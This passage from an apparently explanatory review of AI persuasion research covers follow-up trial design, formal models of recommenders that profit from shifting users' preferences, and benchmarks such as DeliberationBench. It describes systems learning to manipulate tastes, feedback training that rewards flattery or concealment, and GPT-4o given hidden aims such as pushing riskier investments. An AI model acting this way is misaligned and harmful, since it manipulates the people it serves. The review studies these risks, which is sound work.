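Corbett and Tangen found that people who left the trial had started with much the same beliefs as people who stayed. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found no detectable link between leaving and what people believed just after the session. Both results are reassuring, but the trial could still be biased by how the missing people would have answered at two months, which nobody knows.

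Researchers can calculate how much a wrong assumption about the missing people would matter. If a share *q* of a group is missing, and the missing people's beliefs are *d* points higher than the researchers assumed, the group's true average is *q* × *d* points higher than the estimate. An error of 30 points would move the neutral group's average by 6 points, because 20% of that group is missing, and the chatbot group's average by 3.6 points, because 12% is missing.

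Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues did this systematically by filling in the missing answers with statistical predictions, then shifting the predictions in one group at a time by up to 30 points in either direction. Across these scenarios, the chatbot's advantage over the neutral chat shrank by 9.6 to 21.6 points, and the decline was always distinguishable from zero. These figures imply that 41% to 74% of the immediate effect remained at two months. Some scenarios required belief scores above 100, and when the researchers kept every answer on the scale, the upper limit fell to 66%.

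So dropout makes it quite uncertain how much of the effect lasted, but leaves very little doubt that some of it did. The two groups would end up roughly level only if every missing person in the chatbot group had become completely certain of the myth again and every missing person in the neutral group had completely rejected it, which is extremely unlikely.

The chatbot's advantage over the textbook passage is less robust. If the missing chatbot users believed the myth 30 points more strongly than predicted, and the missing readers 30 points less strongly, the estimated advantage of 8.2 points would shrink by 6. The evidence for an advantage was already borderline, with p between 0.025 and 0.080 depending on the statistical model, although the estimate stayed between 7.5 and 8.2 points.

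Dropout can also change the average effect even if no one's change in opinion fades, because some people are persuaded more than others. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began relatively opposed to the policy (at the 25th percentile of support) and 3.7 points among people who began relatively supportive (at the 75th). The researchers note that supporters may have had less room to move. If opponents had been more likely to leave, a follow-up would have found a smaller average lead even if everyone had kept their full change.

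Both effects in a retention figure have to come from the same people, because dropout can change the mix of participants between surveys. Among the participants who completed every session of Corbett and Tangen's trial, the advantage over the neutral chat fell from 34.7 points to 20.0, so 58% of it remained. That is almost identical to the figure for the whole sample, so a changing mix of participants doesn't seem to explain the decline. Preventing dropout is still better than correcting for it. Researchers can pay more for the last survey than for the first and keep the last one short. They can also state in advance how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result.

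### Participants who guess the purpose

The purpose of the conversation would have been hard for anyone in the chatbot group to miss. The model was instructed to present evidence against the person's belief and to describe people who had changed their minds about it and benefited. Participants then rated the same sixteen statements again. Some may have lowered their rating out of politeness, or because they could see which answer the researchers hoped for.

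As in the political experiments, the retained share would look too small if politeness influenced people's first answers and then wore off. The trial allows a rough check, because the textbook passage never mentioned the myth and gave readers much less of a hint about which answer was wanted. If politeness had mattered a great deal, belief should have risen more afterwards in the chatbot group than among the readers. The difference was only 1.6 points, but its interval reaches 8.2, so politeness could still account for much of the chatbot's initial lead over the passage.

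Another demand effect might not wear off at all. A participant may remember for months that psychologists consider learning styles a myth, and mark a statement endorsing them as false because that is clearly the expected answer, while still believing that she is a visual learner. A long delay does little to prevent this, because she only has to remember one fact.

Researchers can detect demand effects by varying what participants think the study expects. They could tell a random third of participants that such conversations usually weaken beliefs, tell another third that they usually strengthen them, and tell the rest nothing. If the ratings follow the hints, politeness is affecting the answers, and the size of the difference between the groups gives an idea of how much. Researchers should give the hints before each survey, including the last, because a demand effect may be strong on the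 first day and absent two months later.

A study can also check whether people are just being polite by making them give up money to keep their answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested AI shopping assistants that promoted sponsored products. When the assistant only placed those products first, people chose one 26.8% of the time. When it tried to persuade them, they chose one 55.5% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that some products would be promoted and had labelled these "Sponsored". The researchers then offered cash in place of the chosen product. People whom the assistant had tried to persuade valued their choices at least as much as people it hadn't, which suggests that they weren't just going along with it.

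That is good evidence that people weren't merely complying, but it concerns a choice they had just made. To test whether the preference lasts, a researcher could offer the swap again a month later or let people choose a new product without the assistant.

### One question, or what people do

Much of this research relies on a person's rating of a single statement, which is noisy and open to interpretation. *The AI's Poker Face* asked participants whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, and deliberately left open what that meant. A participant who moves towards "not far enough" may have changed her mind about equality between men and women, or she may only have changed her idea of what feminism includes. More specific questions about pay, childcare or the law would help to distinguish these two changes.

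Averaging several questions also reduces noise. If each has a reliability of *r* and they all measure the same thing, the reliability of an average of *k* questions is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If four questions each have a reliability of 0.7, their average has a reliability of 0.90. People chosen for an average of 90, on a scale where the typical person scores 40, would then score about 85 the next time, compared with 75 if they were chosen using only one question. Asking several questions is especially useful for moral views, since people often reverse single moral choices within days. But answering a long list of questions just before the conversation may commit people to a position. Asking the questions a few weeks earlier, in a survey that looks unrelated, would avoid most of this problem.

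Even a perfectly reliable scale measures only what people say, which may differ from what they do. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much an AI changed attitudes and how many people it persuaded to sign. The eight strategies in their second experiment differed more than tenfold in their effect on support, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, but much less in their effect on signing. A team that compared only the strategies' effects on attitudes would have learned little about which one gets people to act.

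Demand effects can also influence behaviour. When an AI asks people to sign a petition during a paid survey, those who sign straight away may do so partly to be agreeable. More tedious actions may be a better test. In the first experiment, participants could raise extra money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The AI conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. They measured all of these actions immediately, so the results can't show whether changes in behaviour last longer than changes in attitudes.

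The most useful behaviours for that purpose are ones that people have to keep up. People who signed the petitions agreed to receive emails from the campaign, so researchers could count how many in each group were still subscribed after six months. For beliefs about learning, the equivalent might be how teachers teach. Corbett and Tangen cite surveys in which more than 90% of teachers endorsed learning styles. A follow-up could check whether teachers who had talked with the chatbot were still preparing separate material for "visual" and "auditory" pupils a term later. If they were, a lower rating on a survey would be weak evidence of a lasting change.

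### How many people a small lasting effect takes

A follow-up can avoid every problem so far and still fail because it is too small. Suppose researchers compare two groups of equal size and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people each group needs at the last survey is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and δ is the effect. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A standard deviation of 28 is realistic for a scale from 0 to 100. At two months it was between 25 and 34 in the three groups of Corbett and Tangen's trial.

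Adjusting for people's ratings before the conversation removes the variation in their final ratings that the first ratings predict. This multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the first and final ratings.

| Effect to detect | People per group, no earlier rating | People per group, earlier rating with ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points | 74 | 27 |
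| 4 points | 770 | 280 |
| 1.9 points | 3,400 | 1,200 |
| 1 point | 12,300 | 4,400 |

The first and third rows show the AI's effects just after a political conversation and five to ten months later. Four points is roughly the effect that remained one month after conversations with GPT-4o in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect one-seventh as large takes nearly fifty times as many people.

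The sample sizes in the right column may be too low for long delays, because earlier ratings predict later ones less well as time passes. If the correlation between them is 0.73, as in the ten-day pilot, a study needs about 1,600 people per group instead of 1,200. The sample sizes also include only people who answer the last survey. If 31% drop out, researchers need to recruit nearly 1,800 people per group to end up with 1,200.

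Small studies can make a lasting change look smaller or larger than it is. With 100 people per group and no earlier rating, a study has only about an 8% chance of detecting a true effect of 1.9 points. Most such studies will therefore get a nonsignificant result, which can be mistaken for evidence that the effect has disappeared. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 7.8 points, about four times the true effect. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

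Researchers should choose a study's sample size based on the effect they expect at the end, and publish the interval around their estimate whatever the result. They also have to decide which question the follow-up is meant to answer. Corbett and Tangen used simulations to plan for at least 75 people per group at the follow-ups and kept 100 or more. That was plenty to detect a lasting difference of 20 points from the neutral chat, but far too few to tell whether the chatbot's lead over a textbook passage had shrunk. They could estimate that change only to within about 7 points either way, and narrowing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 1,400 people per group instead of 125.

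## Formal models of AI systems that can change what people want

A recommender system, which chooses what to show people, may score better by changing their tastes than by serving the ones they have. Suppose it has ten rounds with one user, and its score each round is how satisfied she is. If it serves her present tastes, it scores 0.6 a round, or 6.0 in all. It could instead use the first two rounds to show her material that gives her a new taste, scoring only 0.2 each time. If it then scores 0.9 a round by serving that taste for the remaining eight, its total is 0.4 + 7.2, or 7.6.

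A system that maximises total satisfaction would choose the second plan, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate her. But by her original tastes, the new content is worth only 0.1, and the second plan is worth 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, a fifth of the first plan's value.

The new taste doesn't have to last for all eight rounds. If it wore off after three and the system went back to serving her old tastes, the total would be 0.4 + 2.7 + 3.0 = 6.1, still slightly more than the first plan's 6.0. The result also depends on how far ahead the system plans. The first plan scores higher over four rounds (2.4 to 2.2) but lower over five (3.0 to 3.1).

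The user's satisfaction after her tastes change is real, so measuring satisfaction better wouldn't remove the problem. Someone still has to decide whether to judge the outcome by her original preferences or her new ones. The original ones don't automatically take priority, since people also come to love jazz or olives after a few unpleasant attempts.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that designers forecast such changes before they release a recommender. The difficulty is that its records contain what it offered and what people chose, but not what they wanted. The researchers therefore assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices. They write a user's preferences as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a list *x*, and multiply the matching numbers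 and add the results to get her satisfaction, *u·x*. Her chance of choosing the item is then

P(x) ∝ (share of x in what she is offered) × exp(β u·x)

where a higher β means more predictable choices.

A neural network learns to guess each user's next preferences from everything she has seen and chosen. It never receives her true preferences. Instead, a formula turns its guesses into predictions of her next choice, and training rewards the guesses whose predictions are accurate. To test a new recommender, researchers let it recommend items, simulate the user's choice, add both to her history and repeat. Many such simulations give a forecast of how preferences would develop.

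Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, so any change counts as a possible problem. The second is how her preferences would develop if a recommender offered items at random, which approximates having no recommender. They call the changes in this second baseline natural preference shifts.

The penalty scores the same choices three times: by the user's preferences at that point, by her initial preferences, and by her natural preferences. The new objective is the sum of these scores, so the recommender gains less from satisfying preferences it has created.

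The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. The table compares recommenders that planned only for the next choice with those that planned for the long term.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
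|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender scored highest when judged by the tastes it had helped to create and lowest when judged by the tastes people started with. The penalty lowered its score on current preferences by about 30%, which is rather more than the "slightly lower engagement" the researchers describe. The higher sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalised recommenders were optimised for that sum.

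These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody would have in practice. When the researchers used the network's estimates instead, the unpenalised long-term recommender scored 2.05 by natural preferences, although its true score was −1.09. It still scored lower than the penalised one. On this evidence, the method is better suited to comparing two recommenders than to certifying that one is harmless.

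The experiment had no real users, and the researchers chose a setting that rewarded manipulation. The random baseline is also artificial, since few people would put up with a random feed for long. The chronological feed in the experiment on X is a more practical baseline, though it also influences people through the accounts they follow.

### Eight ways to choose the preferences that count

Carroll returned to the problem in 2024 with a partly different team, in the paper that includes the story of Alice and her diet. The paper extends the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a fixed reward function R that scores each step. The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

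Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward MDP as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here θ is the person's state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences, and Θ is the set of possible states of mind. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, so an action can change the person as well as her surroundings.

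They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reachable reward function. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first showing at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later showing at +100. A system that adds up his scores as he gives them breaks even after two showings and comes out ahead from the third. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the rest, so the mathematics can't explain why one change seems sinister and the other welcome.

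The researchers compare eight objectives. The table applies each to the ten-round example, assuming that the user's tastes would have stayed the same without the system.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | Plan it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her preferences at each moment | Changing her tastes, 7.6 to 6.0 |
| Final reward | By the preferences she ends up with | Changing them, at least 7.2 to 6.0 if she doesn't come to dislike the first two rounds |
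| Initial reward | By the preferences she started with | Serving her present tastes, 6.0 to 1.2 |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Serving present tastes, 6.0 to 1.2 |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each moment, but they must develop as they would have without the system | Serving present tastes |
| Myopic reward | By her present preferences, one round at a time | Serving present tastes, 0.6 to 0.2 |
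| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could have, each of which must rate the plan at least as high as having no system | Depends on what she would do without the system |

Four of the eight favour serving her present tastes, but other examples expose problems with each of them.

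Optimizing for initial reward, meaning the preferences a person starts with, can lead a system to manipulate that person, even though it seems to protect against this. If a user believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him and, if he changes his mind, try to change it back. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial wishes could encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that he would otherwise have come to question.

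This objective can even push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. The best policy according to his initial preferences is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he scores every step of his life as a poet at −10.

The natural shifts reward lets preferences develop, but Derek would have kept his ambition without the system, so the result is the same. Constrained real-time reward rules out any policy that alters how preferences develop. In most of the researchers' examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. This constraint would also stop a tutor or therapist from helping someone change in ways she wants.

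A myopic system can't plan to benefit from people's future preferences, but it can still influence them. It may show a user clickbait because she clicks today, even though she will trust its recommendations less afterwards. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait for that reason, but it could also benefit from kinds of influence that take longer to work. Adjusting the planning horizon therefore can't solve the problem in general.

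Carroll and colleagues suggest that real-time reward resembles the way some recommenders learn to maximise clicks, because each click reflects what a person wants at that moment. They consider a person who can change once and never change back. They prove that if the change raises the long-run average score per round above the best achievable without it, every optimal policy will change her when the horizon is long enough, because the accumulated gain eventually exceeds any one-off loss.

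Final reward is more permissive still, because a person's early objections don't count if she later drops them. With Bob, manipulation is rewarded from the first round. The researchers see a similarity to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. Such training can reward flattery or hiding information if that makes the reader prefer the answer.

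ParetoUD, which the researchers devised themselves, requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable (the "UD"). Among the policies that qualify, it selects one that can't be made better according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another. It would allow teaching that a pupil would approve of both before and after being taught.

The result depends on what the user would have without the system, however. If the user in the ten-round example could find things worth 0.4 a round for herself, life without the system would be worth 4.0 by her original tastes, and the plan to change her, worth 1.2, would fail the test. If she would otherwise have nothing to enjoy, 1.2 is better than zero, and the plan would no longer fail by her original tastes. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, and Kanwal and Tran object that this would often happen in practice. Carroll and colleagues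 acknowledge the problem and say that it may then be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

All of this assumes that the designer knows how people's preferences work and how they change. The researchers argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective is difficult even with perfect knowledge. They are right about that difficulty, but a counterexample shows only that an objective can fail. How often it would fail depends on how easily real people's preferences change.

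The framework also cannot directly express meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. Alice had one when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for junk food.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran make meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do while it tries to satisfy people. The one most relevant to lasting change is bounded influence. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

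Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where *d* is some measure of distance. It then sets two limits:

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

If the system in the ten-round example were allowed to raise the user's liking for the new content by at most 0.3, she would value that content at no more than 0.4. The system would do better to serve what she already likes, which she values at 0.6. Here the limit removes the incentive to change her tastes, and nobody has to decide which tastes are better.

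Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap, Δ. A system could let the gap reach δ_max in one step and keep it there. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much Δ grows from one step to the next.

The cumulative budget B accounts for how long a change lasts. If researchers measure the gap once a month for six months, a persuasive conversation that leaves gaps of 12, 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 points uses 26 points of the budget, while a weaker influence that holds the gap at 5 points uses 30. Counting the weaker influence as larger seems sensible if the concern is lasting change. But a shift that never fades will eventually exhaust any fixed budget, so B means little unless the designer also specifies the period it covers.

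A system can also influence someone without changing her expected preferences. If it is equally likely to move them 10 points up or 10 points down, Δ is zero. The constraint in Carroll and colleagues' fifth objective would detect this influence because it compares the whole range of possible paths.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distance, both limits and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

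Their other four constraints address some problems that an influence budget does not. They require that a person's different layers of preference stay in reasonable harmony, that she endorses the outcome at the end, that the system does not increase the factual errors behind her preferences, and that it keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Requiring endorsement at the end has the same weakness as final reward, since Alice ends up content with her unhealthy diet and would endorse it. The rule on factual errors would apply if the assistant had soothed her with false claims about junk food, but not if it had only made her care less about her health. The influence budget would matter more in that second case.

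### The risk of locking values in

Limits on change could protect people from manipulation but also slow down changes they would have good reason to make. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population whose personal assistants learn their values from past behaviour and draw them back towards it. In the simplest version, V is one user's values, M is the assistant's picture of them, and E is the set of values best suited to current social conditions:

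dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The user adapts to her surroundings at speed *w*, the assistant updates its picture at speed *λ*, and *α* is the strength of its influence on her. The researchers call *α* "alignment strength", although here it measures how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her. If conditions change at a constant speed *v*, she settles into following them at a distance of

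lag = (v / w)(1 + α / λ)

With the researchers' default speeds (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, *λ* = 0.1), her lag is 0.04 without an assistant's influence, 0.08 if *α* is 0.1 and 0.24 if *α* is 0.5. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag with *α* at 0.5 would fall to 0.08.

Sudden changes have a similar effect. In one simulation, a weakly influenced population recovered quickly from a large shock, while a strongly influenced one remained badly adapted. People kept using their assistants anyway, because user and assistant still agreed. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

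In the two equations, however, people always catch up once conditions stop changing. With the default speeds, half the gap closes in about 14 steps without influence, 25 steps if *α* is 0.1, and 80 if it is 0.5. The simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. By this calculation, the strongly influenced group would still have had more than a third of the gap to close at that point. People who seem permanently trapped may therefore be recovering slowly, though a delay of years could still be serious.

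In an extended version of the model, institutions respond to what people value, so assistants that delay changes in people's values could also slow changes in social conditions. The researchers call this double stagnation.

Tomašev and colleagues' conclusion that stronger influence always does harm assumes that the assistant knows only the user's past values and that social conditions always change in the right direction. They acknowledge that attachment to older values might protect people if society were abandoning human rights. They propose weakening the assistant's influence when a user is far from E and speeding up its learning. But the assistant would then need to know which values suit the times, and they say that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signs.

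The objection is strongest against objectives based on initial preferences and weaker against an influence budget whose baseline allows for natural change. At an *α* of 0.5, the user's lag is 0.2 greater than it would have been without the assistant, and that gap would count as influence under the budget. A budget could therefore restrain lock-in as well as manipulation. However, it would also restrain an assistant that helped the user adapt faster, because it measures the size of a change, not its direction.

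One could instead give weight to both past and future preferences. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. Suppose that in the ten-round example, judged by the user's new tastes, the old content is worth 0.2 a round and the first two rounds of the second plan are worth nothing. The plan to change the user then scores higher as long as her original tastes get less than about 52% of the weight. Weighting takes both sets of preferences into account, but someone still has to choose the weights.

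### Which quantities experiments can estimate

Δ(t) is the easiest quantity to connect with evidence. If researchers measure a preference with a single rating, Δ(t) is the size of E(t), the gap between randomly assigned groups at time t. The long political follow-up estimated such gaps for attitudes just after the conversation and months later. There is much less evidence for preferences. The trial of warm and cold AI measured the gap in people's interest in AI companionship on the last day of use, but not afterwards.

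| Quantity | What experiments can establish |
|---|---|
| Average shift caused by the AI at a given time | Measurable, if people are randomly assigned and come back |
| How preferences develop without the AI | Measurable as a group average, once researchers choose a comparison |
| How shifts build up or fade with repeated use | Measurable in principle, but few trials repeat the same subject and then follow people up |
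| Strength of the pull towards a user's past values (α) | Not yet estimated; a long trial of a sycophantic assistant could help |
| Speed at which the assistant updates its picture of the user (λ) | The provider could measure this in the system itself |
| How one particular person would have developed without the AI | Not observable |
| Which preferences should count, and how large a budget to allow | A value judgement that data can inform but not settle |

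Experiments estimate averages over groups, so they can't be used to enforce an influence budget for each individual. Even the average effect will look too small if the AI also affects the comparison group, for example through friends who use it. Under double stagnation, users and non-users might barely differ even though the whole society was changing more slowly.

Scoring an outcome by people's original preferences is difficult because they may no longer hold those preferences after the change. Researchers could ask them beforehand to rate possible outcomes, but people often misjudge unfamiliar experiences. Researchers could also ask a comparison group that didn't use the AI to rate what the AI group ended up with. Random assignment makes the comparison group's preferences a fair guide, on average, to what the AI group would have preferred without the AI.

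The persuasion experiments provide little evidence on whether a system would learn to change people because doing so raises its score. In most of them, researchers instructed the AI to persuade. Sharma and colleagues came closer by testing a preference model, which selected disempowering replies no more often than usual. But the model chose between single replies, while the gain in the ten-round example comes only after several rounds. Researchers could train a system on simulated people over many conversations and see whether it starts to cultivate new tastes in them. This would be informative only if the simulated people changed as real people do, which is one reason to build benchmarks on human data.

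## Judging AI systems by how they change people's views

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. The simplest benchmark for influence would have people rate their views before and after talking with each system, and score the system by how much the ratings changed. We would learn very little from that score, because good teaching and manipulation can change a rating by the same amount. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that frightens them into a bad decision. Either AI could change the person's rating of a treatment by 20 points.

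To decide whether a system's influence counts for or against it, researchers need a standard other than how large the change is or how long it lasts. Measuring the change again after three months wouldn't be enough, because a false belief that lasts is worse than one that fades. Finding no change isn't necessarily good either, since a chatbot can sustain a delusion that a friend would have weakened.

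### Four standards for a good change

Accuracy is the easiest standard to apply when a question has a known answer. A policy such as a higher minimum wage has no correct rating, although researchers can still check the claims an AI makes about it. Even with accurate claims, an AI can influence people unfairly by mentioning only the facts that favour one side.

A second standard is the means the AI uses. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons to think over, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They treat manipulation as harmful in itself, even if it fails or happens to lead to a good decision. They call this "process harm" and the damage from a changed belief or action "outcome harm". By their account,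 the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when these cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it depends much more on outcomes.

The third standard is whether the person herself approves of the change. Researchers could ask her beforehand what kinds of influence she would welcome (a meta-preference), then ask her months later whether she stands by her new view. The later answer is weak evidence by itself because, like Alice with her junk food, she may approve only because the AI has changed her. It would be stronger evidence if researchers first told her what the AI had been trying to do and gave her the best case for her old view.

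*The Hidden Puppet Master* similarly revealed the AI's hidden aim to participants and asked them how morally wrong it was. But a participant could condemn the aim and still believe what the AI had told her.

The fourth standard is how people's views change when they have time, good information and a chance to talk with people who disagree. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax might both accept this as a fair way for opinion to change, even though they disagree about which way it should move.

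### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) turns the fourth standard into a test. It uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, which were held between 2019 and 2023 and had 2,460 participants in total. Twenty-nine of the proposals concern taxes, benefits, voting and energy. The other 36 concern chatbots, including whether people should be free to have romantic relationships with them.

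The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. The researchers wanted to test the models' ordinary behaviour, so in the topic conversations they instructed the models only to keep their name and developer secret. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before the conversation and just after it.

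About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the chat had changed their views. Their ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots, though some of this movement is noise.

For their main result, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained more support through deliberation also tended to gain more through the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not detectable among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so just using a chatbot, or seeing the questions twice, probably doesn't explain it.

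The 65 proposals provide somewhat less evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 12 topics and opinions on related proposals tend to move together. The travel group was also about a third as large as the other, so its averages were noisier and a weak association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of whether the association was stronger in one group than in the other would be more convincing than finding that one result is significant and the other is not.

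A correlation can also be high when an AI and deliberation change people's views in different directions or by different amounts. Suppose that deliberation raises support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 points, while an AI lowers it by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The correlation is perfect, although the AI moves people the wrong way on every proposal. A benchmark should therefore also report how often the two changes have the same direction and how much they differ in size.

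An AI could change people's views exactly as deliberation does and still use unfair means. If deliberation increases support for solar power, a chatbot could produce the same increase by exaggerating solar power's benefits. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that AI may change beliefs through very different mechanisms, and they claim only that similar results are initial evidence of desirable influence.

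Opinions moved closer together in the original deliberative polls, but not after the AI conversations. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points in the polls, whereas it rose by 0.11 points after the AI conversations on the political proposals and by 0.10 on those about chatbots. The rise was significant compared with the ratings beforehand (p < 0.01) but not compared with the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

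The evidence that AI failed to bring people together is therefore stronger than the evidence that it drove them apart. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that sycophancy might be responsible, because a chatbot may agree with people more than a fellow citizen would. Another possibility is that people moderate their views when they meet someone who disagrees, and they don't meet anyone in a private conversation with a chatbot.

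All of these comparisons measure immediate change. To measure lasting change, the benchmark would need follow-up surveys after both the AI conversations and the polls, because the effects of deliberation may fade too. If half of the change from deliberation disappeared within three months, an AI that matched it at first and whose effects all remained would no longer match it.

### What a tie between six models means

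The researchers found no significant overall difference between the six models in how they changed people's beliefs. The models did differ on one topic, emissions targets (p = 0.01), but the difference was not significant after correcting for testing 12 topics. If the models all had the same effect, there would be about an 11% chance of getting at least one result that extreme across the 12 topics.

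Ranking the models by their scores would therefore mostly reflect noise, though the models may still differ in influence. Around 3,070 people were spread over six models and 12 topics, so only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model. By a rough calculation, comparing two models on a single proposal would reliably detect only differences of at least 0.7 to 1 point, which is nearly as large as the average participant's total change. Combining the proposals within a topic may help, but moderate differences could still go unnoticed.

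Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of the qualities they were asked about, including how accurate and compelling it was, and rated DeepSeek's model highly. A company couldn't safely use such ratings to judge a model's influence, because a model that people enjoy more doesn't necessarily change their views more or in a better direction.

The benchmark might still detect a model with unusual influence, even if it can't rank ordinary models. Researchers could check this by including a model secretly instructed to mislead people. If its score were about the same as the other models' scores, a good score would be little evidence that a model doesn't mislead people.

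### Estimating the change from the transcript

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so it would be useful if a language model could estimate from a conversation how much the person had changed her mind. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this on conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK who asked for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six versions of the experiment, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. For example, it might encourage someone to make riskier investments or to depend on it emotionally.

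Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then read the transcript, the statement and the first rating, and predicted the second.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
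| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

The correlations are clearly above zero, so the transcripts contain information about who changed. But people's ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points, so predicting no change every time would also give an average error of 15.7. GPT-4o did about 9% better than this, and two of the other models did slightly worse. Giving the models details about each person's background and personality didn't consistently improve their predictions.

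Averaging over thousands of conversations can cancel out random errors about individuals, but not a consistent bias. Llama's bias was similar in size to the average change in this experiment, which the reported effect size implies was only about 3 points after rises and falls offset each other. A bias that was the same for every AI system wouldn't affect comparisons between them, but Llama overestimated the change more when GPT-4o had a harmful aim. It would therefore exaggerate the difference between a harmful assistant and a harmless one.

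Programs that look for manipulative language did worse as measures of belief change. The researchers calculated nine scores based on earlier methods, and only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, was significantly related to how much people's beliefs changed, with a correlation of just 0.14. These programs may still be good at recognising manipulation, as most were built to do, because a chatbot can use guilt or flattery on someone who ignores it, or change someone's mind without any recognisable trick.

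The predictions are also of ratings that people gave right after the conversation. In the long follow-up of political persuasion, only 14% of the immediate effect remained after several months. A program that predicts the immediate change well might therefore be predicting mostly the part that fades. To build a program that predicts lasting change, researchers would have to recontact people and use their later ratings as the target. The follow-ups would be expensive at first, but they might make later systems cheaper to test.

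### How developers test for manipulation

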